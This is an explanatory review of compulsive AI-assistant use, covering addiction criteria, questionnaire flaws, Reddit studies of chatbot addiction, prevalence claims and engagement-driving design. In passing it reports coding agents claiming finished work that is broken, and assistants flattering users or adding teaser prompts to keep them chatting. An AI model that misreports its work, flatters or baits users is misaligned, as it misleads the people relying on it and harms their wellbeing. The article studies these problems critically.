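# Compulsive and excessive use of AI assistants: effects on sleep, attention, thinking and creativity, and whether usage limits help

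## What counts as compulsive use of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model (software that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text) to answer, write or act on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Some assistants, called companion apps, play the part of a friend or partner. Others, called coding agents, write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. Some people say they cannot stop using these programs, and psychologists have begun to ask whether their trouble resembles addiction. A separate worry is about people who can stop easily but hand over so much of their thinking that they may lose the ability to do it alone.

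Whether someone's use of an AI assistant is compulsive depends on loss of control more than on hours of use. A programmer who works with a coding agent for eight hours a day is still in control if they don't think about it between work and the next morning, and can go without it for a two-week holiday with no difficulty. A student may spend only two hours a night talking to a companion app and still have lost control. This student starts at midnight, is failing a morning class for lack of sleep, and has deleted the app three times but reinstalled it within days each time.

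Heavy use means a large amount of use, whether or not it does harm, and the programmer is a heavy user. Compulsive use is use that a person repeatedly fails to control and that continues despite harm to other parts of life, as in the student's case. Researchers mostly study problematic use, a broader category that covers poorly controlled, disruptive use of any severity, and they measure it by questionnaire. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define it as a pattern of using conversational AI that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives.

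Reliance means handing a task or a judgment to the AI, wisely or not. Suh and colleagues distinguish research on reliance, which examines whether a person rightly accepts or rejects the system's output on a given task, from research on problematic use, which examines whether people can control their use at all. Reliance is one kind of cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task demands. It may harm unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without AI, usually after a period of using it. The programmer might do terribly on a test of unaided performance and still have no difficulty putting the AI aside. A token limit caps how much text or computation a user may consume, and a session cap ends use after a set time. Either could easily stop the programmer long before it stopped the student.

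Researchers often blur these distinctions. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that they used the word "dependence" in different ways. Some papers defined it as addiction, some as compulsive use, some as over-reliance, and a few did not define it. The reviewers then grouped the studies by what their questionnaires measured, which gave three categories: compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance, and emotional dependence on the AI for comfort or company.

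### Six components of addiction

Much of the thinking about addiction without a drug goes back to gambling research. In *A "Components" Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* (2005), Mark Griffiths argued that all addictions share six components. The right-hand column below applies them to the student.

| Component | Meaning | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity becomes the most important thing in life and dominates thoughts, cravings and behaviour | Spends lectures composing tonight's messages |
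| Mood modification | The activity brings a "buzz" or a numbing escape | Opens the app to stop feeling anxious |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Once felt calm after twenty minutes, now needs two hours |
| Withdrawal | Stopping brings unpleasant feelings or physical symptoms | Is irritable and restless on nights without the app |
| Conflict | The activity clashes with relationships, work or study, or with the person's own wish to stop | Is failing a class and wants to quit |
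| Relapse | Old patterns return after a break, often at full strength | Reinstalls the app and is soon back to two hours |

Griffiths calls a behavior an addiction only if all six components are present, so a person who feels fine after stopping, or whose habit conflicts with nothing else in their life, does not qualify. His rule of thumb for telling a healthy enthusiasm from an addiction is whether it adds to the person's life or takes away from it.

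Griffiths uses the term "reverse salience" for an activity that dominates a person's thoughts only when they can't do it. Smokers can smoke while doing other things, so they may not think much about cigarettes until a 24-hour flight makes smoking impossible. Someone who keeps an AI assistant open all day might likewise notice no preoccupation until the service goes down.

Critics object that salience and tolerance also occur in people who are merely enthusiastic. Griffiths (2019) replies in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* that his definitions already include harm, and he blames questionnaire writers for leaving it out. He agrees with the critics that high involvement differs from pathological involvement, and says he cannot think of a researcher in the field who would equate them.

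### The nearest recognised diagnosis

No diagnostic manual lists AI addiction. The two most important manuals are the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM). According to a September 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, it was "far too early" to consider adding chatbot diagnoses to either, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and few systematic studies existed. Researchers also disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists.

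The closest official relative is gaming disorder, which the World Health Assembly recognised in May 2019 as part of the ICD's eleventh revision, ICD-11. The full text, which a French hospital catalogue reproduces in CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, describes a persistent or recurrent pattern with three features:

1. impaired control over gaming, for instance over when it starts, how often it happens, how long it lasts and when it ends;
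2. increasing priority for gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities;
3. continuation or escalation despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area. It normally has to last at least 12 months, though a clinician may accept a shorter period if the symptoms are severe and every other requirement is met. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the disorder affects only a small proportion of people who play video games.

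The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder do not include hours of play. In *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) stress that frequent gaming alone does not justify the diagnosis. They also note that ICD-11 leaves out tolerance and withdrawal, which Griffiths treats as essential. So if the student felt no ill effects on nights without the app, Griffiths would not call it an addiction, but a clinician reasoning by analogy with ICD-11 still might. The DSM's fifth edition has a longer list of criteria, including deception and escapism, but its "internet gaming disorder" has been a tentative category since 2013.

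Even a recognised diagnosis of this kind can be unstable. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 60.4% of the people with a gaming diagnosis had a different diagnostic status a year later, perhaps because the sample contained many mild cases. A new diagnosis for chatbot use would probably be no more stable.

### What a questionnaire score can show

Compulsive use of AI assistants has no diagnosis, so researchers measure it with scales. Sen-Chi Yu, Hong-Ren Chen and Yu-Wen Yang published a widely used one, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, in 2024. Respondents rate their agreement with each of its 11 statements from 1 to 4, so totals run from 11 to 44. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial, uses an 11-item version for chatbots in general, with answers from 1 to 5. Its items include "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot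 usage but without success" and "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot". Others cover lost sleep, procrastination, hiding one's use, and turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

Some of these statements imply much more trouble than others, but all count equally toward the total. Suppose the programmer strongly agrees that thoughts of the assistant linger, that they often open it without planning to, and that they spend more and more time on it, but strongly disagrees with the other eight statements. On the five-point version, the programmer's total is 3 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 23. The student would also total 23 by strongly agreeing with three different statements, about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, and excessive use despite problems, and strongly disagreeing with the rest. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at their individual answers or, better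 still, interview them.

There is also no agreed score above which use counts as compulsive. Suh and colleagues gave an adapted ten-item version to 114 US adults in August 2025. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 7 people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of 3. That midpoint is only the middle of the answer scale, and no published cutoff applied because the team had changed the items and the scoring. It would therefore be wrong to report that 6% of users are addicted.

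The statements may also not measure a single thing. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, tested a translation on 301 adults. The answers were consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but the statistical model in which one underlying trait drives all 11 answers fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.819, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and its error measure was 0.178, where they want less than about 0.08. Tiring and İslamoğlu still call the scale valid, which seems generous. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses a nine-item scale, with items on preoccupation, withdrawal, deception and neglect of other activities. The items did not work in fully the same way across countries, so comparing national averages is risky.

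People can be emotionally attached to an AI assistant without using it compulsively. The survey in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) included the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" and another about getting upset when cut off from ChatGPT for a while. Someone could agree with both and still log off at a set time every night. The randomized trial sensibly measured emotional dependence and problematic use with separate sets of questions.

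Asking people whether they are dependent doesn't settle what counts as compulsive use either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. When participants explained what dependence meant to them, they talked about chronic use, efficiency and delegation. That sounds more like heavy use combined with reliance than like the student at midnight.

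### How many people use assistants, and for what

More than a billion people now use AI. Milton and colleagues cite 2025 survey research that found the number of adult chatbot users had doubled since 2023. Many people have at least tried chatbots for emotional purposes. Surveys collected by Suh and colleagues found that roughly one in five US adolescents and young adults have used chatbots for mental health advice, and over a quarter of adults have used them as a personal therapist.

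Figures like these include people who did it only once, and they don't measure how much of someone's use it makes up. Companionship looks much less common as a main reason for using AI. In the sample of 114, 38% strongly agreed with every statement about practical motives, such as finding information or learning. Only 4% strongly agreed with every statement about social motives, such as relieving loneliness, and 45% strongly disagreed with all of them. The sample is small and not representative, and it probably leans towards emotional use, since many of its members had earlier spent five weeks having personal conversations with an AI in an experiment. Still, even 1% of a billion users would be ten million people.

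### Correlation, random assignment and effect size

Most studies of problematic AI use survey people once and look for correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between how often people used AI and how problematic their use was. Frequency therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in problematic-use scores (0.44² ≈ 0.19). People who used AI more often tended to score higher, but frequency alone was a poor predictor of how problematic a person's use was.

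Lonelier people in the same study reported more problematic use (*r* = 0.29), but this correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Loneliness may lead people to use AI more, AI use may leave less time for friends, or something else, such as a bad year, may cause both the loneliness and the problematic use.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides who uses an assistant, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and any later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the use. In a 2024 experiment that Suh and colleagues later followed up, 89 people were randomly assigned to use an assistant for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 carried on as normal. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a technology for a time and compare them with people who keep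 it. Dropouts can bias the results of either design. Of the 149 people in the 2024 experiment, 35 did not complete the survey a year later, and they had been more impulsive on average than those who did.

To compare results across different scales, researchers use an effect size, often written *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A year after the experiment, the group with the assigned conversations averaged 1.68 on problematic use and the other group averaged 1.52. Dividing the difference of 0.16 by the standard deviation of about 0.68 gives a *d* of roughly 0.23. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group would score higher than about 59% of the second.

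Luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about 22 times in 100, so the result was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out an effect, because only 69 and 45 people were left in the groups, and the plausible range runs from about −0.15 (a slight benefit) to 0.6 (a moderate harm). People who had held the assigned conversations were also lonelier. That gap was larger, with a *d* of 0.43, and luck alone would produce one at least that big about 2 times in 100. But loneliness was one of eight outcomes. With eight independent tests, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will cross the usual 5-in-100 line by luck, and after correction for this the loneliness result was no longer significant.

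## Do people become addicted to AI chatbots?

Some people lose control over their use of AI chatbots, and a few of their accounts match nearly everything psychologists mean by addiction. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Most of the evidence comes from people who call themselves addicted or from questionnaires that may count enthusiasm, or even career worries, as signs of a disorder.

### People who say they are addicted

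The most detailed accounts come from Reddit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked for forums where people discussed chatbots alongside words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and chose 14 that focused on AI, addiction or general advice. From each forum they took the posts closest in meaning to a query about chatbot addiction, screened them by hand, and added up to three of the top comments on each post. This gave 794 entries, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and April 2025. They kept the 334 in which people reported their own addiction.

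Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The table lists the seven most common symptoms, five of which are among Griffiths's six components of addiction.

| Symptom | Entries (share of the 197) |
|---|---|
| Salience | 109 (55%) |
| Conflict | 63 (32%) |
| Emotional dysregulation (trouble managing feelings) | 47 (24%) |
| Relapse | 45 (23%) |
| Withdrawal | 38 (19%) |
| Mood modification | 28 (14%) |
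| Cognitive change (a change in mental abilities, such as weaker writing) | 24 (12%) |

These figures are rough because nobody asked the users about each symptom. Someone who writes only about repeatedly deleting the app may also be failing at school. Still, conflict, meaning harm to the rest of the user's life, appears in just 63 of the 334 entries (19%), and such harm is a large part of what separates an addiction from an absorbing hobby.

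One user described all five Griffiths components in the table. Only the AI chats still excited this person, who tried to take up old hobbies but ended up back on the phone. The user always downloaded the app again after deleting it. Doing anything else made the user's chest hurt, and only chatting relieved the stress.

Even this account lacks the sixth component, tolerance. Shen and colleagues did not find its usual form, a need for ever more time. They did find that people came to use chatbots more widely, with more conversations open at once and more kinds of task or emotional support, and they suggest that this may be a form of tolerance. That seems unconvincing, since people who find a tool useful tend to find more uses for it. Griffiths requires all six components, so by his rule the user with the aching chest isn't addicted, though the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder don't require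 tolerance.

Shen and colleagues assigned 224 of the entries to three types of addiction:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries). The user is immersed in fictional worlds, often with a whole cast of characters, and comes to prefer them to real life. In 22 entries the user described maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One long-time daydreamer said a chatbot modelled on a public figure had made the problem far more intense.
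- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 entries). The user treats the chatbot as a partner, friend or relative, like the student in the previous section. Loneliness came up in 23 entries. Among those with symptoms, 36% reported trouble managing their feelings, against 17% in the roleplay group.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 entries). The user asks question after question, often in the belief that this is productive, while other responsibilities slide. Only nine of these entries mentioned symptoms, so percentages for this type mean very little.

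The types overlap. A user might love one character and also write that character into long stories, in which case the three coders agreed on a primary type. Sexual content appeared in 23 entries and was not limited to one type. Few entries concern plain questions and answers, which is much closer to what most people use an assistant for. The choice of forums may have shaped that split, but it suggests that a person with a roleplay or companion habit is more likely to develop a problem than someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets.

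The "genie" in the study's title refers to users getting exactly what they want with minimal effort. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), published by the University of British Columbia, where Shen is a doctoral student, says the research suggests that this quality "is fuelling AI addiction". The study can't show that, because it has no comparison group of people who get what they want just as easily and stay in control.

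Teenagers tell similar stories. *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, from Drexel University, describes an analysis of 318 Reddit posts about dependency or overreliance on Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. The posters gave their age as 13 to 17. About a quarter of the posts suggested that the teenager was using the app for emotional or psychological support, and just over 5% mentioned brainstorming, creative activities or entertainment. Some posters said their overuse had led to lost sleep, trouble at school or strained relationships.

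The Drexel team found all six of Griffiths's components, including tolerance. Matt Namvarpour, the first author, says the patterns of conflict, withdrawal and relapse suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". That description is fair for teenagers who kept quitting and coming back, but finding six components across 318 posts is much easier than finding all six in one teenager. The team also stretched salience to mean, in Drexel University's description, a deepening emotional attachment to the bots in place of people. A teenager could be very fond of a character and still think about it for only ten minutes a day.

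Nobody checked any of these accounts against the posters' school records or medical histories. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a patient whom a psychiatrist did examine, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictions. He used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all modelled on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and the psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

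Two hours of use a day was enough to harm the man in this case. It is less clear whether he had an addiction or a depression that he expressed through chatbot use. Vasiliu warns that current diagnostic methods often fail to make this distinction for problematic internet use in general.

### Motives, measured a year earlier

Reddit posts describe people whose use is already out of control, while Suh and colleagues tried to find out what precedes problematic use. In August 2024, 114 US adults rated four motives for using AI: to escape from stress or problems, to relieve loneliness, to be entertained, and to get information or learn. A year later, the same people answered questions about problematic use.

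People with stronger motives of any kind tended to have higher problematic-use scores, with correlations of 0.51 for social motives, 0.43 for escape, 0.42 for entertainment and 0.31 for practical motives. People who had reported any social or escape motive later scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who had reported none. The four motives overlapped too much to tell which mattered most. When the team put them all into one statistical model, none was significant by itself.

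Suh and colleagues then asked whether motives were linked to problematic use through how often people used AI or through what they used it for. They measured emotional use by agreement with two statements, about using AI to overcome difficulties and to manage feelings. For social motives, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link with problematic use, and frequency of use for about 22%. People whose social motivation was one standard deviation higher in 2024 scored, on average, 0.60 standard deviations higher on emotional use in 2025. Among people with the same social motivation, those one standard deviation higher on emotional use scored, on average, 0.62 standard deviations higher on problematic use. Multiplying the two gives 0.37, out of a total link of 0.48. The same calculation for frequency of use gives about 0.10.

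For escape motives, emotional purpose accounted for 52% of the link and frequency for 17%. Even for practical motives, emotional purpose accounted for more of the link than frequency did (94% and 39%). The last two percentages add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate model, and people who use AI for emotional purposes also tend to use it more often. Suh and colleagues caution that the percentages are unstable in a sample this small and that only their order should be considered.

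Emotional use could plausibly lead to loss of control, but the study can't show that it does. Participants reported their purposes and their problems in the same survey, so people who were already struggling may have turned to AI for comfort. The team also measured problematic use only once, so some participants may already have had the problem in 2024, when they stated their motives. The 2024 experiment, which assigned emotional conversations at random, produced no clear rise in problematic use.

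The questionnaire is another reason for doubt. One of its statements is about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it "to manage my feelings", so part of the link comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The team also left out two of the original statements, about anxiety when cut off and failed attempts to cut down, because another scale in the survey covered them. They added one about becoming fully absorbed, and the resulting score reflects loss of control less directly than the original did.

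On the scale from 1 to 5, 78% of these people averaged below 2 and nobody reached 4, so the results describe differences among people who were mostly fine. The reasons one person scores 1.9 and another 1.3 may have little to do with what happened to the man with five virtual lovers.

### Are researchers turning a habit into an illness?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that researchers are repeating an old mistake by calling chatbot use addictive. New technologies have often set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them quickly, and psychologists have a history of treating everyday behavior as a disease. At least four scales for ChatGPT addiction already existed when they wrote, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. They say researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control,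 psychological distress and functional impairment before calling a behavior addictive, and they found no such evidence for chatbots. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Their paper came out before either Reddit study, and it now looks less convincing as an argument that there are no real cases. People have since described failed attempts to quit, distress and neglected schoolwork in some detail. Shen and colleagues offer their data as a reply to this criticism. But self-reported impairment on a forum is weaker evidence than the critics asked for, and one psychiatric case doesn't meet their standard either.

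Their complaint about the scales has held up better. Dagnino and colleagues traced where the 37 studies in their review got their questionnaires. Researchers had adapted scales for social media, smartphones, computers, mobile apps and, in one case, fast food. Most of the scales took their criteria wholesale from research on behavioral addiction. That assumes from the start that trouble with AI has the same structure as trouble with gambling or gaming, and a study built this way can hardly discover otherwise. (Both Reddit teams also worked from Griffiths's list, though Shen and colleagues could at least report that one item was missing.)

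Some scales measure things other than addiction. One "dependence on AI" scale has five components, including a need to maintain an updated image, a search for external validation and a fear of personal obsolescence. An accountant who dreads losing a job to AI could score high on all three without having trouble logging off. Five other studies in the review used this scale. Another questionnaire combined an item about control, "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", with two items that aren't about control, "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information".

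The 37 studies define "dependence" differently, so a headline about "AI dependence" could be based on measures of compulsive use, trust in the chatbot's answers, affection for it, or career anxiety. The samples are also narrow, with 20 of the studies on college or university students and 17 from China, and nearly all the studies relied on surveys.

Researchers have the same argument about older technologies. Gaming disorder has official criteria, but social media addiction does not, and *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) challenges the standard questionnaires for it. These questionnaires also borrow from substance use disorders and combine the answers into a single score, which researchers use to sort people into healthy and pathological users and to estimate how common the problem is. Chatbot researchers copied this method when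 it was already disputed.

The chatbot scales most likely mix people in trouble with people who are merely keen, in unknown proportions. Dagnino and colleagues found that higher scores for compulsive use consistently went with more depression, loneliness and social anxiety and with lower self-esteem, which one wouldn't expect if the scales detected only enthusiasm. Part of this link may again come from the scales' statements about using AI to relieve bad feelings, but probably not all of it.

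People also use words like "dependent" loosely about themselves. Among the young adults Milton and colleagues surveyed, the 74 who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. The dependent group was also much more likely to report becoming fully absorbed. Yet they typically answered "strongly disagree" to a statement about being unable to bear losing access, and only five used chatbots for companionship. This is a reason to be careful with Shen and colleagues' data. Of the 334 entries, 137 report an addiction without mentioning any symptoms, which makes them weaker evidence than the other 197.

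Addiction is also hard to identify because losing a companion hurts whether or not the user is addicted. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users on a Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and distress, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. But people react in much the same way to the death of a pet. To count as withdrawal in a useful sense, these feelings should at least come with other signs of lost control, such as using the app through the night or failing to cut back before the change.

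Even the bond may be weaker than it sounds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They describe people's involvement as a wide spectrum. Vasiliu, in a separate review of 48 publications, also prefers a spectrum to an established disorder. That position is reasonable, but a spectrum can still include severe cases, and 12 studies are too few to rule them out.

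### How common is it?

There seems to be no estimate of chatbot addiction from a nationally representative sample. Vasiliu reports figures from two studies of other groups. In a study of Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. The number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys, so some of the rise may be due to who dropped out. In the other study, 33% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed "addictive patterns". The study counted an average of 18.3 interactions with AI a day as part of its evidence of compulsive checking, but a student could easily reach that number while revising one essay.

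Vasiliu's section on prevalence gives no cut-off for either figure, which makes both nearly meaningless. In Suh and colleagues' sample, lowering the cut-off from an average score of 3 to 2 would raise the rate of problematic use from 6% to 22%.

In *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, researchers surveyed 241 students and classed those who scored above 40 as at risk. Total scores ran from 16 to 80, and the average was 38, only two points below the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 43% of the students would be above it.

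To support the threshold, the team used K-means clustering, which divides scores into as many groups as the researcher requests. The two resulting groups were centred on 31.8 and 52.6, and the team considered the threshold of 40 validated because it was close to their midpoint, 42.2. But K-means will split any set of varied scores in two, including the heights of a random crowd, so the midpoint is no evidence of a natural boundary between healthy and addicted users. Moving the threshold from 40 to 42.2 would also reclassify roughly 18 of the 241 students, again assuming a bell curve. A better test would be to interview students on both sides of the threshold and see which had lost control of their chatbot use.

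The Reddit studies can't show how common addiction is, because both teams picked posts that were already about addiction or dependency. According to a 2026 Pew survey cited in Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, 64% of American teenagers and around 50% of American adults, or roughly 130 million adults, use chatbots. If only one in a thousand of those adults had lost control, that would be 130,000 people, easily enough to write every post in both studies. The posts might look the same if the rate were one in twenty, or 6.5 million people.

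## Why are AI assistants hard to put down, and how far are they like games and social media?

AI assistants share several features with slot machines, games and social media that could make them hard to put down. The strongest evidence is about messages that discourage people from leaving. These messages keep people chatting, but only for about a minute in the main experiment. Most of the other explanations rest on analogy and personal accounts.

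In 2025, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, who later worked on the Reddit study of chatbot addiction, proposed a list of features that might make chatbots hard to put down. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, chatbots give answers that vary unpredictably, display them immediately and visually, send notifications, and reply with empathy and agreement. The list was theoretical and did not establish how much each feature matters.

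### Unpredictable rewards

A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of attempts, as a slot machine does. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains that such schedules produce behavior that is more persistent than under fixed schedules and takes longer to fade once the rewards stop. Shen and Yoon argued that chatbots work the same way, according to the extract in *Sycophancy and Addiction* (2026), because each attempt brings a slightly different answer and uncertainty about a reward tends to raise dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* makes the same case about programming with a model, which sometimes does surprisingly well and sometimes fails comically.

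*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) adds an idea from gambling research, the "loss disguised as a win", as when a slot machine takes 20 cents, pays back 15 and plays a celebratory noise. Thomas thinks hundreds of lines of new code can have the same effect when they contain hidden bugs. Some survey evidence fits this idea. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often saw coding agents claim completion while parts were missing or broken, and 72% found coding more enjoyable with agents. But 72% also said agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks, which is a simpler reason to enjoy using them.

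Unpredictable rewards are also very common, occurring in activities such as fishing and applying for jobs. Unlike a gambler at a slot machine, a programmer using an agent can often improve the results by describing the task more clearly. If unpredictability were the main attraction, agents should become easier to put down as they become more reliable, unless people respond by giving them harder tasks. An experiment could test this by randomly varying an agent's reliability and measuring who has trouble stopping, but nobody seems to have run one.

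Rewards are supposed to be more powerful when they come quickly. In *Just one more prompt*, bensadik estimates that the cycle of idea, prompt and result takes about thirty seconds with a coding agent. A slot machine spin takes only a few seconds, so bensadik is wrong to say that coding agents are faster.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides good evidence on how much speed matters in ordinary use. It studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models. On busy days, an AI provider's answers slowed for reasons unrelated to the question. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Visitors who waited around 40 seconds were about as likely to continue as those who waited 10.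 In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share who continued was 3.6 points lower. Making a fast assistant even faster therefore probably does little to keep people asking questions.

The same site accidentally tested the effect of how answers are displayed. Visitors normally watched the text appear as the model wrote it, but to save money the site sometimes showed a stored answer all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear and 29% when it was shown all at once. The display made no detectable difference to whether they asked a second question, but few did in either case, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. So far, watching the text appear seems to improve people's opinion of an answer more than it encourages them to continue.

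### A coding evening without stopping points

Programmers used to have to wait for code to compile (turn into a form the computer can run), for slow tests to finish and for colleagues to review their work. bensadik argues that these delays gave them a chance to notice that it was 2 a.m., and that coding agents have removed the delays.

Suppose a programmer starts adding a calendar to an app at 8 p.m. Each round of writing a prompt, waiting for the agent and testing the result takes about ten minutes. The programmer thinks the next round has a one-in-three chance of finishing the job, and would gladly give up an hour of sleep to have it finished tonight. Another round is therefore worth 20 minutes of sleep (a third of 60) and takes only about 10, so continuing is sensible. It looks just as sensible after each failed round, so the programmer can still be working at 3 a.m., after forty rounds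 of ten and a half minutes each.

The programmer's mistake is estimating that each round has a one-in-three chance of success. If that were right, ten rounds in a row would fail on only about one evening in 58, so by a quarter to ten the programmer has good reason to doubt it. But the rounds don't look like failures. The agent reports that the calendar is finished, and it nearly is, except that it shows the wrong day for users in Japan. Fixing that breaks the reminders. bensadik describes a developer whose feature looked done when it was 80% done, and who needed more prompts for the last fifth than for everything before it. Continuing also does more harm later in the night, because a ten-minute round at 9 p.m. takes away no sleep, while one at 2:30 a.m. shortens a night that is already short.

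Coding agents are a poor guide to when work is finished. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked five models to refactor 60 codebases (tidy the code without changing what it does). All five kept editing when no further changes were needed, and they often resumed editing after stopping if the requests continued. Most of the edits were superficial rewrites that made the code longer. A programmer who keeps asking for improvements will therefore keep getting something new to test.

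The same thing happens without AI. Players of the strategy game Civilization have been promising themselves "just one more turn" since 1991. The lack of pauses also doesn't trap most people who work with AI tools. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that many reported difficulty cutting down or emotional reactions to losing access, but their descriptions of everyday work rarely showed loss of control or serious disruption. Missing stopping points may explain how someone keeps going longer than planned one evening, but not why this happens to one programmer every night and to a colleague with the same agent twice a year.

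### Agreeable and personal replies

People like AI assistants that agree with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic (flattering and overly agreeable) model 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, though the experiments did not track whether they did.

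*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood rather than because its advice was better. The lower satisfaction is the most worrying result about agreeableness, because it suggests that an assistant can make talking to people less attractive. Still, someone can prefer a sycophantic assistant to a friend without finding it hard to stop using it.

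AI assistants can flatter users without their developers intending it. As Thomas points out, developers train models to give answers that people like, and people like praise. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on messages chosen to provoke unhealthy social behavior, such as flattery or posing as a substitute for friends. Across the models, 54% of the checks for flattery found it. Because the messages were chosen to provoke such behavior, we can infer little from this figure about everyday conversations. But the Grok models' failure rate across all checks fell from 67.3% to 13.8% within 19 months, so these habits can be reduced.

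There is much less evidence on personalisation and memory. Customisation came up in 22 of the 125 roleplay entries that Shen and colleagues collected from Reddit. One user had built a copy of a celebrity crush and found that adding his voice made the situation especially hard. A companion that remembers two years of conversations is probably also hard to replace, much like a game character that took hundreds of hours to build. Showing how much memory matters would take an experiment that switched it off for some users.

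*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who are in love probably talk longer whatever the chatbot writes.

### Follow-up offers and difficult goodbyes

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do more. Journalists call the teasing offers "chatbait". Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept proposing headache cures, each supposedly quicker than the last. On Instagram, AI characters messaged Shroff first.

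Companies can apparently switch chatbait on and off by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before the user's messages. In March 2026, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* tested eight models without a system prompt. None of 864 answers contained a teaser, nor did any of 450 answers to a question about raking a yard, which had often produced teasers on ChatGPT's website. The website stopped producing them between 16 and 17 March, apparently for several models at once. The paper concludes that a change to the system prompt probably caused the teasers, which fits the evidence well.

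Without a system prompt, the assistants still made plain offers of extra work in 6% to 71% of answers, depending on the model. Many of these offers are just good service. If someone asks for a packing list, an offer to adapt it for rain may save them a message. The test counted offers but did not measure whether they made anyone stay longer.

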